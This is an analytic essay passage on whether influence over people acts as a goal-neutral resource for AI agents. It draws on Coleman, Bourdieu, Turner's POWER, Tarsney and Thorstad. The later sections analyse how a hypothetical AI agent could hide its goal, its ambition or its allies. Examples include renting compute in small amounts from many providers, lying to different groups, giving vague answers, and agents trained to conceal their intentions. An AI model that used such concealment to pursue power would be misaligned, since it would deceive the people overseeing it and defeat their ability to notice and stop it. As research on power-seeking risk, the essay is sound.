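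A few successes like this would not make a resource fungible by Baldwin's standard, which requires it to work on most people in most matters, because almost any resource works on someone. West Germany's promise depended on its fear of the Soviet Union. France felt less need of American protection and left NATO's military command in 1966. In the mid-1960s it exchanged large amounts of its dollars for gold, and the American army did not help the United States stop it.

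The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Art's argument is strongest on scope and Baldwin's on domain. Protection has a wide scope, because a country that badly needs it may give almost anything in return, much as Emerson's dependent friend can be drawn into crime. But its domain is narrow, because it moves only those who need it. The medical adviser's expertise has a wide domain of a million people but a narrow scope of one subject. An agent with a new aim can therefore use threats or protection for many new requests, as long as the people it now needs depend on it.

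Researchers would have to count the failures too to find out how often this works. Baldwin (2000) later proposed a framework for evaluating influence attempts of any kind, with examples mostly from economic sanctions and military force.

### What connections cost

Most influence in daily life comes from knowing people who will help, rather than from force or official authority. In a 1988 article, *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, Coleman called this social capital, meaning the features of relations between people that make it easier for them to get things done. One form is the favour that someone is owed, which he compared to a credit slip. A person who has helped many neighbours holds many slips and can call them in later, as long as the neighbours tend to return favours.

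Coleman stated that social capital is only partly fungible. A tie that helps with one action may be useless or even harmful for another. For example, strong norms in a community can make its streets safe at night but also discourage people from trying new ideas that would benefit everyone.

His best-known example is the wholesale diamond trade in New York. Merchants let one another take bags of stones away to examine in private, with nothing to stop the other person from swapping a good stone for a fake. They could do this because they belonged to a close Jewish community whose members intermarried and attended the same synagogues. A merchant who cheated would have lost his ties to family and community as well as his customers. This trust spared the merchants expensive insurance, but none of them could have sold his share of it to a newcomer. The ties behind it might also have been a burden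 to a merchant who wanted to break with the community's customs.

Coleman also gives examples on the other side. In one, some New York printers who operated a machine called the Monotype formed a social club. Employers later used the club to find workers, and later still it helped a party in the printers' union stay organised after losing power. The club served aims its founders had not had in mind, but those aims all mattered to printers, so the new users needed much the same people as the old ones.

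In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that an agent can use money to gain useful connections, but only slowly and with effort. Money buys some things immediately, but others are available only through people who feel obliged to help, and they won't feel obliged unless someone has kept up the relationship for years before needing it. Bourdieu thought the delay was essential because it turns a debt into gratitude. For example, repaying a dinner invitation with cash the same evening would insult the host by treating the meal as a purchase.

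The buyer also has to put in work. Choosing a present that suits a friend takes thought, which makes it more than a transfer of money. Bourdieu regards this effort as an investment that may bring a return much later, though in purely economic terms it looks like waste. The giver must seem to expect nothing, and often has to half believe it himself. This makes the investment risky, because the recipient can decline to return the favor when nobody has stated the obligation, and the giver can't complain without admitting what he wanted.

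An AI agent could do some of this work easily, since it can remember a million birthdays and write a million thoughtful letters. It would have more trouble avoiding the delay. People might also value the letters less once they knew how little effort each one took, just as most people are unmoved by a birthday message from their bank.

Bourdieu's account complicates the precautionary motive for holding money. An agent that is unsure of its future aims has good reason to keep its wealth in cash, but if its next aim requires willing friends, it can't buy them when it needs them. It may do better to spend some of its money early on connections with many kinds of people, even though some will never be useful.

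### A market in control

Influence behaves much like money in one case, when actors can trade control over events. Coleman modeled this mathematically, first in *The Mathematics of Collective Action* (1973) and more fully in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). In his model, some actors control certain events, such as the passage of a bill, and each actor cares more about some events than others. An actor can therefore give up control over events that matter little to it in exchange for control over events that matter more. For example, a legislator might vote for a colleague's bridge in return for the colleague's vote on farm prices.

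Each actor divides a total interest of 1 among the events. Two rules then determine what everything is worth:

value of an event = the sum, over all actors, of interest in the event × the actor's power

power of an actor = the sum, over all events, of control over the event × the event's value

Control over an event gives an actor power only if other people want that control, and what powerful people want counts for more. The two rules depend on each other, but they can be solved together if total power is set to 1.

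Take two actors who each control one event. Actor 1 puts 0.2 of its interest in its own event and 0.8 in actor 2's. Actor 2 puts 0.4 in actor 1's event and 0.6 in its own. Let *p* be actor 1's power, so that actor 2's is 1 − *p*. Actor 1 controls event 1 and nothing else, so its power equals the value of that event:

*p* = 0.2*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)

This gives 1.2*p* = 0.4, so *p* is 1/3. If actor 2's interest in event 1 rises to 0.8, the equation becomes *p* = 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). This gives 1.6*p* = 0.8, so *p* rises to 1/2, even though actor 1 controls the same things as before.

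In Coleman's model, actors spend their power in proportion to their interests. Actor 1 therefore spends 0.8 of its power on event 2 in both cases, but gains more control in the second case.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actor 2's interest in event 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Actor 1's share of power | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Control over event 2 that actor 1 can buy | 40% | 80% |

This is Emerson's theory expressed as a market. With two actors, actor 1's share of power is actor 2's interest in event 1 divided by the sum of that interest and actor 1's interest in event 2. Actor 1 can therefore also gain power by becoming less interested in event 2. If actor 2's interest in event 1 had stayed at 0.4 while actor 1's interest in event 2 fell from 0.8 to 0.4, actor 1's power would also have risen to 1/2.

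With only two actors, then, a change in actor 1's goal changes how much power it has. In a market with thousands of actors, one actor's goal would hardly affect the value of anything. An agent whose control made up 1 percent of the total value could exchange it for control of equal value over medical events or shipping events, and a new goal would change only which events it chose. Influence would then be a goal-neutral resource, and its transfer would be close to 1.

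Actors can trade influence only if they can hand control to one another. A legislator can do so by voting as a colleague asks, but the medical adviser can't make its patients trust somebody else. They must also keep their bargains. Legislators usually vote in public, so each can see whether the other has kept a promise. In most elections, the ballot is secret and buying votes is illegal, partly to prevent this kind of market.

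Partial control over an event must also have value. In the model, 40 percent of the control is worth half as much as 80 percent. Under majority rule, however, 40 percent of the votes may be worth nothing, just as four signatures were worth nothing to the agent that needed six.

The model also measures how much actors care about an event but not which outcome they want. In the example, actor 1 gains power when actor 2 becomes more interested in event 1. But if both actors want the same outcome, actor 2 can keep its power and let actor 1 bring that outcome about. Actor 2 is then lucky in Barry's sense and has no reason to give actor 1 anything in exchange for control of the event.

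Finally, the sale must not destroy the influence the agent is selling. The medical adviser can't sell its patients' trust, but it could sell recommendations that rely on that trust. A drug company would probably pay well for a recommendation to a million people, and the adviser could spend the money on shares in the shipping company. It would then have exchanged medical influence for money and money for control of ships, even if no patient ever took its advice about shipping. The price would depend on how many patients still followed its prescriptions, and some would stop if they learned that a drug company was paying for the advice.

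## Can an agent's power be ranked without knowing its goal?

In Coleman's market, each actor's power is a single number, but calculating it requires knowing what all the actors want. People who worry about future AI agents don't have that information. They would like to know whether some positions give an agent more power whatever its goal, because they could then expect agents to seek those positions. Several researchers have tried to define power so that positions can be compared without knowing the agent's goal, but influence over people is hard to fit into any of their definitions.

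### An average over many goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019) measure power without knowing the agent's goal by averaging over many possible goals. They describe a world as a set of states that an agent can move between, and represent the agent's goal as a reward function, which gives each state a value. They score a state by the average of how well a perfect planner starting there could do under each of many reward functions. They call this score POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

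Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of this line of research, gives the formula:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over reward functions *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. A reward *t* steps away counts γ*ᵗ* as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

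Suppose an agent can choose one of *n* final states and then stays there forever. If each state is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, the agent's POWER is the expected value of the best one, which is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). With only one final state, as when someone has switched the agent off, its POWER is 1/2. With two it is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more POWER, and that under certain conditions agents tend to do best by keeping their options open. Here "tend to" means that the claim holds for most ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. For example, the rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to a shutdown state and two other states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on.

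A position with more POWER is not always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis, contains an example in which one position has POWER of 3/4 and another 2/3, yet the first is the best choice only a third of the time. These numbers result if the agent can reach three final states from the first position and only two of them from the second, but can reach those two sooner from the second. The first position is then the better choice only when its extra state is the best of the three. For the same reason, an agent might pass up a chance to win a large following if it could reach its goal sooner without one.

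A resource can also have a high average without being goal-neutral, because the average doesn't show how unevenly the resource helps across goals. Suppose there are ten possible goals, and the agent has no chance of reaching any of them unaided. A sum of money would give it a 50 percent chance of reaching whichever goal it has. A following of patients would guarantee success at the five goals that concern health and do nothing for the other five. Both average 0.5, so they look equally powerful. But if an agent with a health goal switches to another goal, the transfer for money is always 1, while the transfer for patients is 1 if the new goal is also about health and 0 if it isn't.

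### Adding other people

The original version of POWER has one agent in a world that follows fixed rules. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended it to several agents. They imagine someone working on a project with a team. If the teammates carry out every request, she can get whatever result she wants, and if they sabotage the work she can get very little, although her own abilities are the same in both cases. Their definition therefore includes the other players' strategies:

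POWER of a player = average over that player's possible goals of the best reward the player could expect, given what the others are doing

This agrees with Baldwin, who argued that power depends on the other party as well as on the one who has it. It also means that calculating the score requires first working out what the others will do, which adamShimi, a commenter on the post, pointed out is a difficult problem in itself.

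Stavrianos and Turner then look at games where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if another loses. They prove that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The two sums are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose, for example, that two players each show a coin, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins by continuing to show heads, and the second could win by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although only one point is available. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than half a point, so their POWER adds up to 1.

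Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it odd that players have more total power the worse they all play. Turner replied that our intuitions are probably wrong here. The result seems reasonable for influence, since much of an agent's power over people may come from those people's mistakes. Jia Tan, for example, would have had less power over XZ Utils if other developers had been checking the download packages.

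A more serious limit of the definition, for our purposes, is that the players in these games choose at the same time, without seeing one another's goals. Averaging over one player's goals therefore keeps everyone else's behaviour fixed, so an obliging team helps as much with a plan to ruin the company as with a plan to save it, which is hidden transfer. If the teammates can see the goal and object to it, their behaviour changes with the goal, and there is no single set of strategies to hold fixed.

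In a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Harris and Suo tested a related definition with two simulated agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other an AI. The human first learned how best to move for each of many random goals. The researchers then froze its behaviour and let the AI learn the best response, again for many random goals, to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that people seem to stand still. They then calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions.

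When the two agents had identical goals, they had identical POWER scores. When their goals were unrelated, the human tended to score low in positions where the AI scored high, with a correlation of about −0.5 on a three-by-three grid. In a 31-cell maze, the human had less POWER when the AI stood at a junction than when it stood in a corridor, even if the human stood in the same place.

In some runs the agents could not share a cell, so each could block the other's way. When they planned only a short way ahead, both scored lower side by side. This gave both a reason to keep apart, and their scores conflicted less than when they could share a cell. When they planned far ahead, their scores conflicted more, and the AI scored highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. That position scored high because the human was inside the corridor.

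Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs drawn from a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are. The experiments also make the AI's position look better than it would be among real people, because the human learned its behaviour before the AI arrived and doesn't adapt. It never changes its route to avoid a trap or considers what the AI's goal might be.

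Turner has since become more doubtful about treating reward functions as specifying goals, a step that all this work relies on. The copy of the Stavrianos post on his website now opens with a warning that this is a misconception. In his view, rewards shape an AI system's behaviour during training, and the resulting system need not want reward.

### Power as a set of possibilities

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) compares power without using averages. He takes a fixed list of possible outcomes and asks which "lotteries", or ways of dividing probability among those outcomes, an agent could bring about from its current position. An agent in a more powerful position has a larger set of lotteries to choose from.

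Tarsney assumes as little as he can about the agent's goal. The agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility and doesn't value every outcome equally. The observer has no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another, and can't rule out any pattern of preferences. Tarsney then asks whether such an agent would choose the more powerful of two positions. The answer depends on what it means for one set to be larger.

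| In what sense the set of lotteries is larger | How likely the agent is to choose that position |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: it contains every lottery in the other set, and more | More likely than not |
| Interiority: it extends beyond the other set in every direction | Almost certain |
| Inclusion, after swapping the labels on the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| Interiority, after swapping the labels on the outcomes | More likely than not |

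Interiority is the closest of these to a goal-neutral resource. An agent might gain power in this sense by getting more money, energy or computing power, since these would raise its chances of achieving its goal, whatever that was. Tarsney treats this as an approximation and says it involves "quite a bit of idealization", because even money doesn't help with every end.

Influence over patients would at best be a case of inclusion, in which the agent can do more about health and can still do everything it could before. But if it has to spend its days answering medical questions, or if its fame makes people watch it more closely, it loses some of its earlier options, and neither set of options contains the other. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve tradeoffs like this, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank them.

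Swapping the labels allows more comparisons, because they then depend only on how much an agent can do, not on which outcomes it can bring about. But these comparisons also predict less, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. Going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, 1/3 of outcome 2 and 1/6 of outcome 3. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

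If outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped, going down offers everything that going up does, plus one more lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 still goes up and an agent that prefers outcome 2 still goes down, so both choices are equally likely. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would go down anyway. Similarly, another million patients would make the medical adviser's position more attractive to an agent that cares about health, but not to one that wants ships.

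Tarsney also gives an example of power that rests entirely on other people. Some friends ordering a pizza are so meek that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Their motives don't affect this power because the friends respond only to the request. If they also cared why someone wanted mushrooms, two friends with different motives would have different sets of lotteries, and the position would have no fixed amount of power.

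### A veto and a sponsor

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts which one an agent with an unknown goal will probably choose. To illustrate the proof, suppose a town will build a clinic, a school, a park or a depot on a piece of land. The town chooses by drawing lots, and each option has one lot.

An agent with a veto can remove one option, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. An agent with sponsorship can give one option two extra lots. That option then has three of the six lots, or a chance of 1/2, and the others have a chance of 1/6 each.

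Suppose an easily pleased agent values the depot at 0 and every other option at 1. With a veto, it removes the depot and is certain to get a value of 1. As a sponsor, it can't remove the depot's one lot, so its expected value is 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, valuing the depot at 1 and everything else at 0, has an expected value of 1/2 as a sponsor but only 1/3 with a veto.

| The agent's goal | Value of a veto | Value of being a sponsor |
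|---|---|---|
| Anything except the depot | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only the depot | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A complete ranking has to put the veto first, put the sponsor first, or call them equal. Putting the veto first is wrong for a population in which most agents are hard to please, putting the sponsor first is wrong for one in which most are easy to please, and calling them equal is wrong for both. Tarsney's assumptions about unknown goals allow for either population.

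If an agent values the four outcomes at *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, from best to worst, the veto is worth (*a* + *b* + *c*) ÷ 3 to it and being a sponsor is worth (3*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) ÷ 6. The agent prefers the veto exactly when *b* + *c* is greater than *a* + *d*, that is, when its two middle outcomes are together worth more to it than its best and worst together. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal cannot tell whether this is true.

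An average like Turner's can't rank the veto against the sponsor. If each outcome's value is picked at random, with any amount between 0 and 1 equally likely, the four values average 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 from best to worst, and the veto and the sponsor are both worth 0.6 on average. A researcher could break the tie by assuming that most agents are easy to please, but that would be an assumption about their goals.

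Influence over people can give an agent something like a veto, if its followers would boycott a company at its request, or make it something like a sponsor, if they would work hard for one of its projects. Tarsney's result means that, without knowing the agent's goal, nobody can say in general which group gives it more power. The main exception is near-absolute power, which would attract almost any agent.

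### Whose preferences should count?

Researchers on voting had a similar dispute some twenty years earlier. Critics thought the Banzhaf index missed something important because it ignores what the members of an assembly want. Braham and Holler (2005) defended such measures in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. They argued that power is an ability to affect outcomes, and that people keep an ability even when they don't wish to use it. They concluded that power must come from the rules alone.

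Napel and Widgrén (2005) replied with *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. They favoured measuring a member's power by how much the result would change if that member's wishes changed, after allowing for how everyone else would respond. That response depends heavily on what the others want.

Suppose that in the assembly with members holding 50, 49 and 1 votes, the members with 50 votes and one vote agree about everything. Together they can pass or block anything, so the member with 49 votes never affects the result. According to Braham and Holler, that member still has the power that the rules give it, because it could pass a motion with the largest member if their wishes matched. Under Napel and Widgrén's approach, it has no power as long as the other two agree, although it would have some on average over many possible sets of wishes.

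Braham and Holler have a good case for leaving out the member's own preferences, since including them would confuse power with luck. But their argument works best where there are written rules, as in voting, where a vote counts the same whatever the voter's reason for casting it. No rule sets the value of a patient's trust, and the patient may withdraw it after learning how it will be used. To measure influence over people, we therefore have to include what those people want.

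Stavrianos and Turner adopt a natural compromise by letting the agent's goal vary while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. This works for a member of an assembly whose colleagues vote on each motion without caring who else supports it, but not for an agent whose supporters respond to its goal.

### Measures for practical use

These difficulties have not stopped researchers from building measures of power and testing them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want AI agents to increase people's power without having to guess what those people want. They measure a person's power in bits:

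power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)^ζ

Because ζ is greater than 1, reliable control counts for more than a gamble. Suppose ζ = 2, the value used in the test. If someone can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so she has one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, her chance of reaching each one is at most 1/2. The sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has zero bits.

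The chances in this formula depend on other people. Heitzig and Potham include a person's expectations about what others will do, which may come from social norms, and they allow for her mistakes. Someone with too many options chooses badly among them, so an extra option can reduce her power.

In a test of the idea on a small grid, a locked door separated a simulated human from the place it wanted to reach. The robot did not know the human's goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Opening the door would have helped with any goal on the other side, so this is a clear case of power that doesn't depend on a particular goal, although it is power over a door rather than over a person, who could object.

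Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their measure could also encourage manipulation. If people could achieve more by holding false beliefs about one another's behaviour, the robot might give them those beliefs. For example, someone who believes a false rumour that everyone else is going to cooperate might cooperate too.

Their measure also requires someone to write the list of goals. Suppose the list has eight goals about health and one about shipping. An agent that can achieve any of the health goals for certain has three bits of power, and one that can achieve only the shipping goal has none. If we instead listed health as one goal and divided shipping into eight routes, the scores would swap, even though neither agent's abilities had changed.

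Thorstad finds a similar weakness in Turner's theorems. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can wander and count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most agents would tend to go there. We could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another, but that reply relies on more than the number of states. It also weakens the argument that agents will avoid shutdown because shutdown offers only one state.

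An older measure, empowerment, does not require a list of goals. As Heitzig and Potham explain, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 to measure how much information an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. An agent with eight actions, each certain to lead to a different state, has an empowerment of three bits. But the measure treats all differences between states alike. It therefore ranks an agent that can only send people one of 1,024 greetings (ten bits) above an agent that can only cast the deciding vote on whether to go to war (one bit).

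*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates something similar from records of what AI agents do in language games and web browsing. The estimates closely matched how well the agents performed on tasks in those settings. This is useful evidence that a measure that doesn't specify a goal can track general ability. The measure probably works because the tasks in each setting need much the same skills, such as finding the right page and filling in a form. We can't assume the same of the tasks that someone might do with a million patients.

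### Ten million dollars or the presidency

Part of the difficulty may be that people use the word "power" for several things. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three:

- Resource control power is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions.
- Goal robust power is being well placed to achieve one's own goal even if circumstances change. For example, a traveller with money for a taxi can still catch her flight if the bus breaks down.
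- Goal agnostic power is what someone has if an observer who doesn't know their goal would still expect them to achieve it.

According to Levinstein and Rushing, the President of the United States has more resource control power than anyone else in the world. But the presidency is only somewhat powerful in the goal-agnostic sense, because it gets in the way of many goals. A president can't easily play professional baseball or avoid the press. They think nearly everyone would accept an easy ten million dollars, while many people would go out of their way to avoid becoming president.

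The comparison is slightly unfair because the presidency comes with a job and the money doesn't. More people might accept the president's influence if it came without the duties and scrutiny. But influence over people usually comes with duties. The medical adviser has to keep giving good advice, and Hollander's leaders lose their standing if they neglect their role.

Money doesn't help with every goal either. Levinstein and Rushing say it is of little use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk. They also imagine a great mathematician who would find money useful enough to cross the street for ten million dollars, but who might not spend years getting rich because she would rather spend them proving theorems.

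Thorstad thinks that arguments about AI often overlook this difference. In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help with many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad objects that agents care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will take over the world needs the even stronger claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

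He also doubts that we can learn what an agent is likely to want by shuffling its values. If he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would make him a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most of the possible shuffles would make him a criminal. But these extra options don't make him any more likely to have turned out a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

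Tarsney has a partial answer. An agent might dislike seeking power, but if we know nothing about its preferences, we have as much reason to think it might enjoy it. On balance, it would still be more likely to choose the more powerful position. This reply depends on our knowing little about the agent's preferences. Thorstad thinks that training gives modern systems a fair grasp of morality. As evidence, he describes asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer in a conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do while working towards a goal on its own.

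Both of them concern what an observer should expect of an agent whose goal is unknown. Levinstein and Rushing point out that the agent itself doesn't care what the observer believed beforehand. If it wants a shipping company, it has no reason to prefer a resource because that resource would also have helped with many other goals. It may value influence over a few dozen shareholders more than influence over a million patients, even if the latter would score far higher on every measure that averages over goals.

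## Does gathering influence reveal a goal more than gathering money or compute does?

An agent that neglects a million patients to win over a few dozen shipping shareholders may be choosing well for its goal, but anyone who notices can make a good guess at what that goal is. If it had earned money instead, its goal would have been much harder to guess. People who know the goal can refuse to help, warn others or interfere.

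People who watch an agent gather resources might learn that it is seeking power, what it wants the power for, or who its allies are, and they can learn one of these without the others. If a stranger buys half the empty land around a town, the neighbours can tell that he has large plans but may not know whether he will build a factory or a golf course. Members of a sailing club can see whose friendship a newcomer wants when he buys everyone drinks, but they may not be able to tell whether he is seeking power or just likes boats.

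Goal exposure means revealing what an agent wants power for. Even if its goal stays hidden, an agent may have good reason to hide its ambition and its allies. A government can break up a company that has grown too powerful without knowing what its owners had planned, and a rival can lure away an agent's allies without knowing why the agent wanted them.

### Measuring goal exposure

Suppose an observer thinks an agent has one of two goals and gives the first a probability of *p*. Information theory measures the observer's uncertainty in bits:

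uncertainty = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is one bit when the goals are equally likely, as with a coin toss, and zero when the observer is sure. Goal exposure is the average amount by which watching the agent reduces it:

goal exposure = uncertainty before watching − average uncertainty after watching

This quantity is called the mutual information between the agent's goal and its actions.

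Suppose the medical adviser wants either to control a shipping company or to improve public health, and an observer considers the two goals equally likely. Both goals require money, so the adviser is equally likely to take on paid work under either one. Seeing it earn money doesn't change the observer's odds, so the goal exposure is 0 bits.

Courting the shipping company's shareholders reveals more about the adviser's goal. The adviser does this with probability 0.8 if its goal is to acquire the company, and with probability 0.1 if its goal is to improve public health (it might be looking for cheap transport for vaccines). If the observer sees it courting them, the probability that its goal is to acquire the company rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent.

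| What the observer sees | How often this happens | Chance that it wants the company | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| It courts the shareholders | 45% | 89% | 0.50 bits |
| It doesn't | 55% | 18% | 0.68 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty is 0.60 bits, so the goal exposure is 0.40 bits. Part of that exposure comes from the second row, because an adviser that leaves the shareholders alone probably doesn't want the company.

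In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used a measure of this kind to train simulated agents. One agent, Alice, knew which of two corners of a small grid held a reward and which held a penalty. A second agent, Bob, had to work this out by watching her. The researchers first trained Alice alone, with either a bonus or a penalty for actions that revealed her goal.

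With the bonus, Alice's first move showed which corner she was heading for. With the penalty, she went straight up the grid and turned left or right only when she had to. She lost nothing by this, since both routes were equally long, but Bob took about 30 percent longer to reach the reward than he did when Alice had the bonus. An Alice trained with neither the bonus nor the penalty helped Bob nearly as much as the one with the bonus, because she had no reason to avoid routes that revealed her goal.

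In a second game, Alice had to fetch a key before she could go through a door to the reward. She could take the key to the right door, or hide her goal by taking a longer path to a master key that opened both doors. Without a penalty for revealing her goal, she took the shorter path, and Bob, who started closer to the doors, beat or tied with her almost every time. When the researchers added the penalty, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied with her much less than half the time.

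An agent can collect money without revealing its goal, because money is useful for many goals. Influence over shipping shareholders is useful for far fewer, so gathering it tends to reveal more about what the agent wants. Keeping the goal secret may slow the agent down, since getting rich first and buying help later may take longer than asking for help now.

These were tiny worlds with two possible goals, and Bob had a lot of practice at reading Alice. Strouse and colleagues point out that their measure gives an upper limit on what an observer can learn, and a less able observer may miss much of it. In the shipping example, the observer needs to know that courting shareholders is eight times as likely under one goal as under the other. Someone who had never thought about how to take over a shipping company might conclude nothing from the adviser's new friendships.

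### Why asking for help gives more away

The figure in the shipping example is high because only certain people can help the adviser get the company, and few of them are useful for anything else it might want. Seeing the adviser court the shareholders raises the odds that it wants the company eightfold. If it also courts the harbour authorities, and that is again eight times as likely under the shipping goal, the odds become 64 to 1, or about 98 percent (assuming the two choices are independent given the goal). Gathering dollars doesn't build up evidence this way, because a second dollar is no more informative about the goal than the first.

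Supporters also ask what their support is for. A shop will sell a hammer without asking what the customer plans to build, but a shareholder will probably want to know why her medical adviser is asking for her vote. She has good reason to ask if, as Hardin thought, trust depends on expecting someone to look after one's interests. The agent then has to tell the truth, lie or avoid the question, and avoiding it may look suspicious if most honest agents would answer.

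Requests for support are also visible to many people. A person who buys shares quietly deals with a broker, who has seen thousands of similar orders. If an agent asks fifty shareholders for their votes, any of them can tell a journalist, including those who said no.

The difference is probably smaller than this suggests. Some kinds of influence reveal nearly as little about an agent's goal as money does. An agent with almost any goal might want a reputation for keeping its promises, or a large audience that enjoys its company, so gathering either is weak evidence of which goal it has. An agent can also gain influence by doing ordinary work well, and then nobody asks what the influence is for. The XZ Utils maintainer, for example, gave Jia Tan control over releases because the project needed help.

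Money also reveals an agent's goal once the agent spends it on something specific. Buying shares in a shipping company exposes the goal about as well as courting the shareholders does. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must usually report it publicly, and one who wants control must disclose that purpose. But an agent can earn money for ten years and reveal its goal only in the last month. If Bourdieu was right that useful friendships take years to build, an agent that needs friends has to start revealing its goal much earlier.

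The figure of 89 percent also depends on starting from even odds. Suppose only one medical adviser in a thousand wants a shipping company. Seeing an adviser court the shareholders then raises the odds that it wants the company from 1 to 999 to 8 to 999, which is still a probability of less than 1 percent. Most advisers that do this will have some innocent reason, so the observer has far too little evidence to act on. An agent with a rare goal may therefore be able to court the people it needs quite openly, as long as more ordinary goals would explain the same behaviour.

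### What a large purchase of compute reveals

Small amounts of computing power are easy to rent without attracting attention, but large amounts are hard to acquire unnoticed. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so an order for a hundred thousand of them stands out. A large data centre also needs land, planning permission and a connection to the power grid, so officials, electricity companies and neighbours will know about it long before it starts running.

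These people learn that somebody has large ambitions but little about what they are, because the same machines can design medicines, trade shares or run a propaganda campaign. We can extend the earlier example by also asking whether the agent is ambitious or modest. Suppose the observer thinks both are equally likely, and that an ambitious agent makes a huge purchase of compute with probability 0.8 and a modest one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that none of these probabilities depends on the agent's goal. The purchase then reveals 0.40 bits about the agent's ambition and 0 bits about its goal. Courting the shareholders could instead reveal the goal but not the ambition, if a modest agent that wanted the company would do it as readily as an ambitious one.

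Purchases of compute can sometimes reveal a specific goal too. A buyer who puts a data centre beside a stock exchange probably wants to trade quickly, and one who orders laboratory equipment along with compute probably wants to do biology. Gathering influence might also show how ambitious an agent is, since an ambitious agent might court more people than a modest one. Still, an agent worried about being stopped because of its size has reason to avoid conspicuous purchases of compute, while an agent that wants to hide its purpose has more reason to be careful about whom it befriends. Renting compute in small amounts from many providers would help an agent hide its size, because each provider would see only an ordinary customer.

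### False answers and vague ones

An agent could lie about its goal. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no effort or resources to make and that nobody can enforce. In the earlier example of ten landowners, an agent that wants a clinic tells them so, and an agent that wants a shipping depot also says it wants a clinic, because the landowners wouldn't sign if they knew the truth. Both kinds of agent are certain to say "clinic", so the statement has a goal exposure of 0 bits. Hearing it would not make a landowner who understood this any more confident of getting a clinic.

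A statement that doesn't bind the speaker can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead. A driver on a narrow road who signals that she will pull to the left is probably telling the truth, because she doesn't want a collision either. But an agent's account of its own goal is least reliable when people would object to the real one, which is also when they most need to know it.

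Listeners can get more information by asking for something expensive. Suppose that before signing, the landowners want the agent to spend three million dollars of its own money on medical equipment that it can't resell. An honest agent that values the clinic at five million dollars would agree. A dishonest agent that values the depot at only two million would refuse, so the landowners could tell the two apart. But a dishonest agent that values the depot at ten million would also buy the equipment. The landowners would then learn nothing, but the deception would have cost the agent three million dollars, much as Alice had to walk farther to keep her secret.

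Keeping up a lie creates other problems for the agent. If it has told the landowners one story and the harbour authorities another, it has to keep the two groups from talking to each other. It also has to go on acting as though its story were true. For the medical adviser, that could mean years of looking after patients when it would rather be working on ships.

A vague answer is easier to keep up than a lie, because fewer later actions will contradict it. Candidates in elections are often vague, and political scientists have studied whether people will support someone who won't say exactly what they want.

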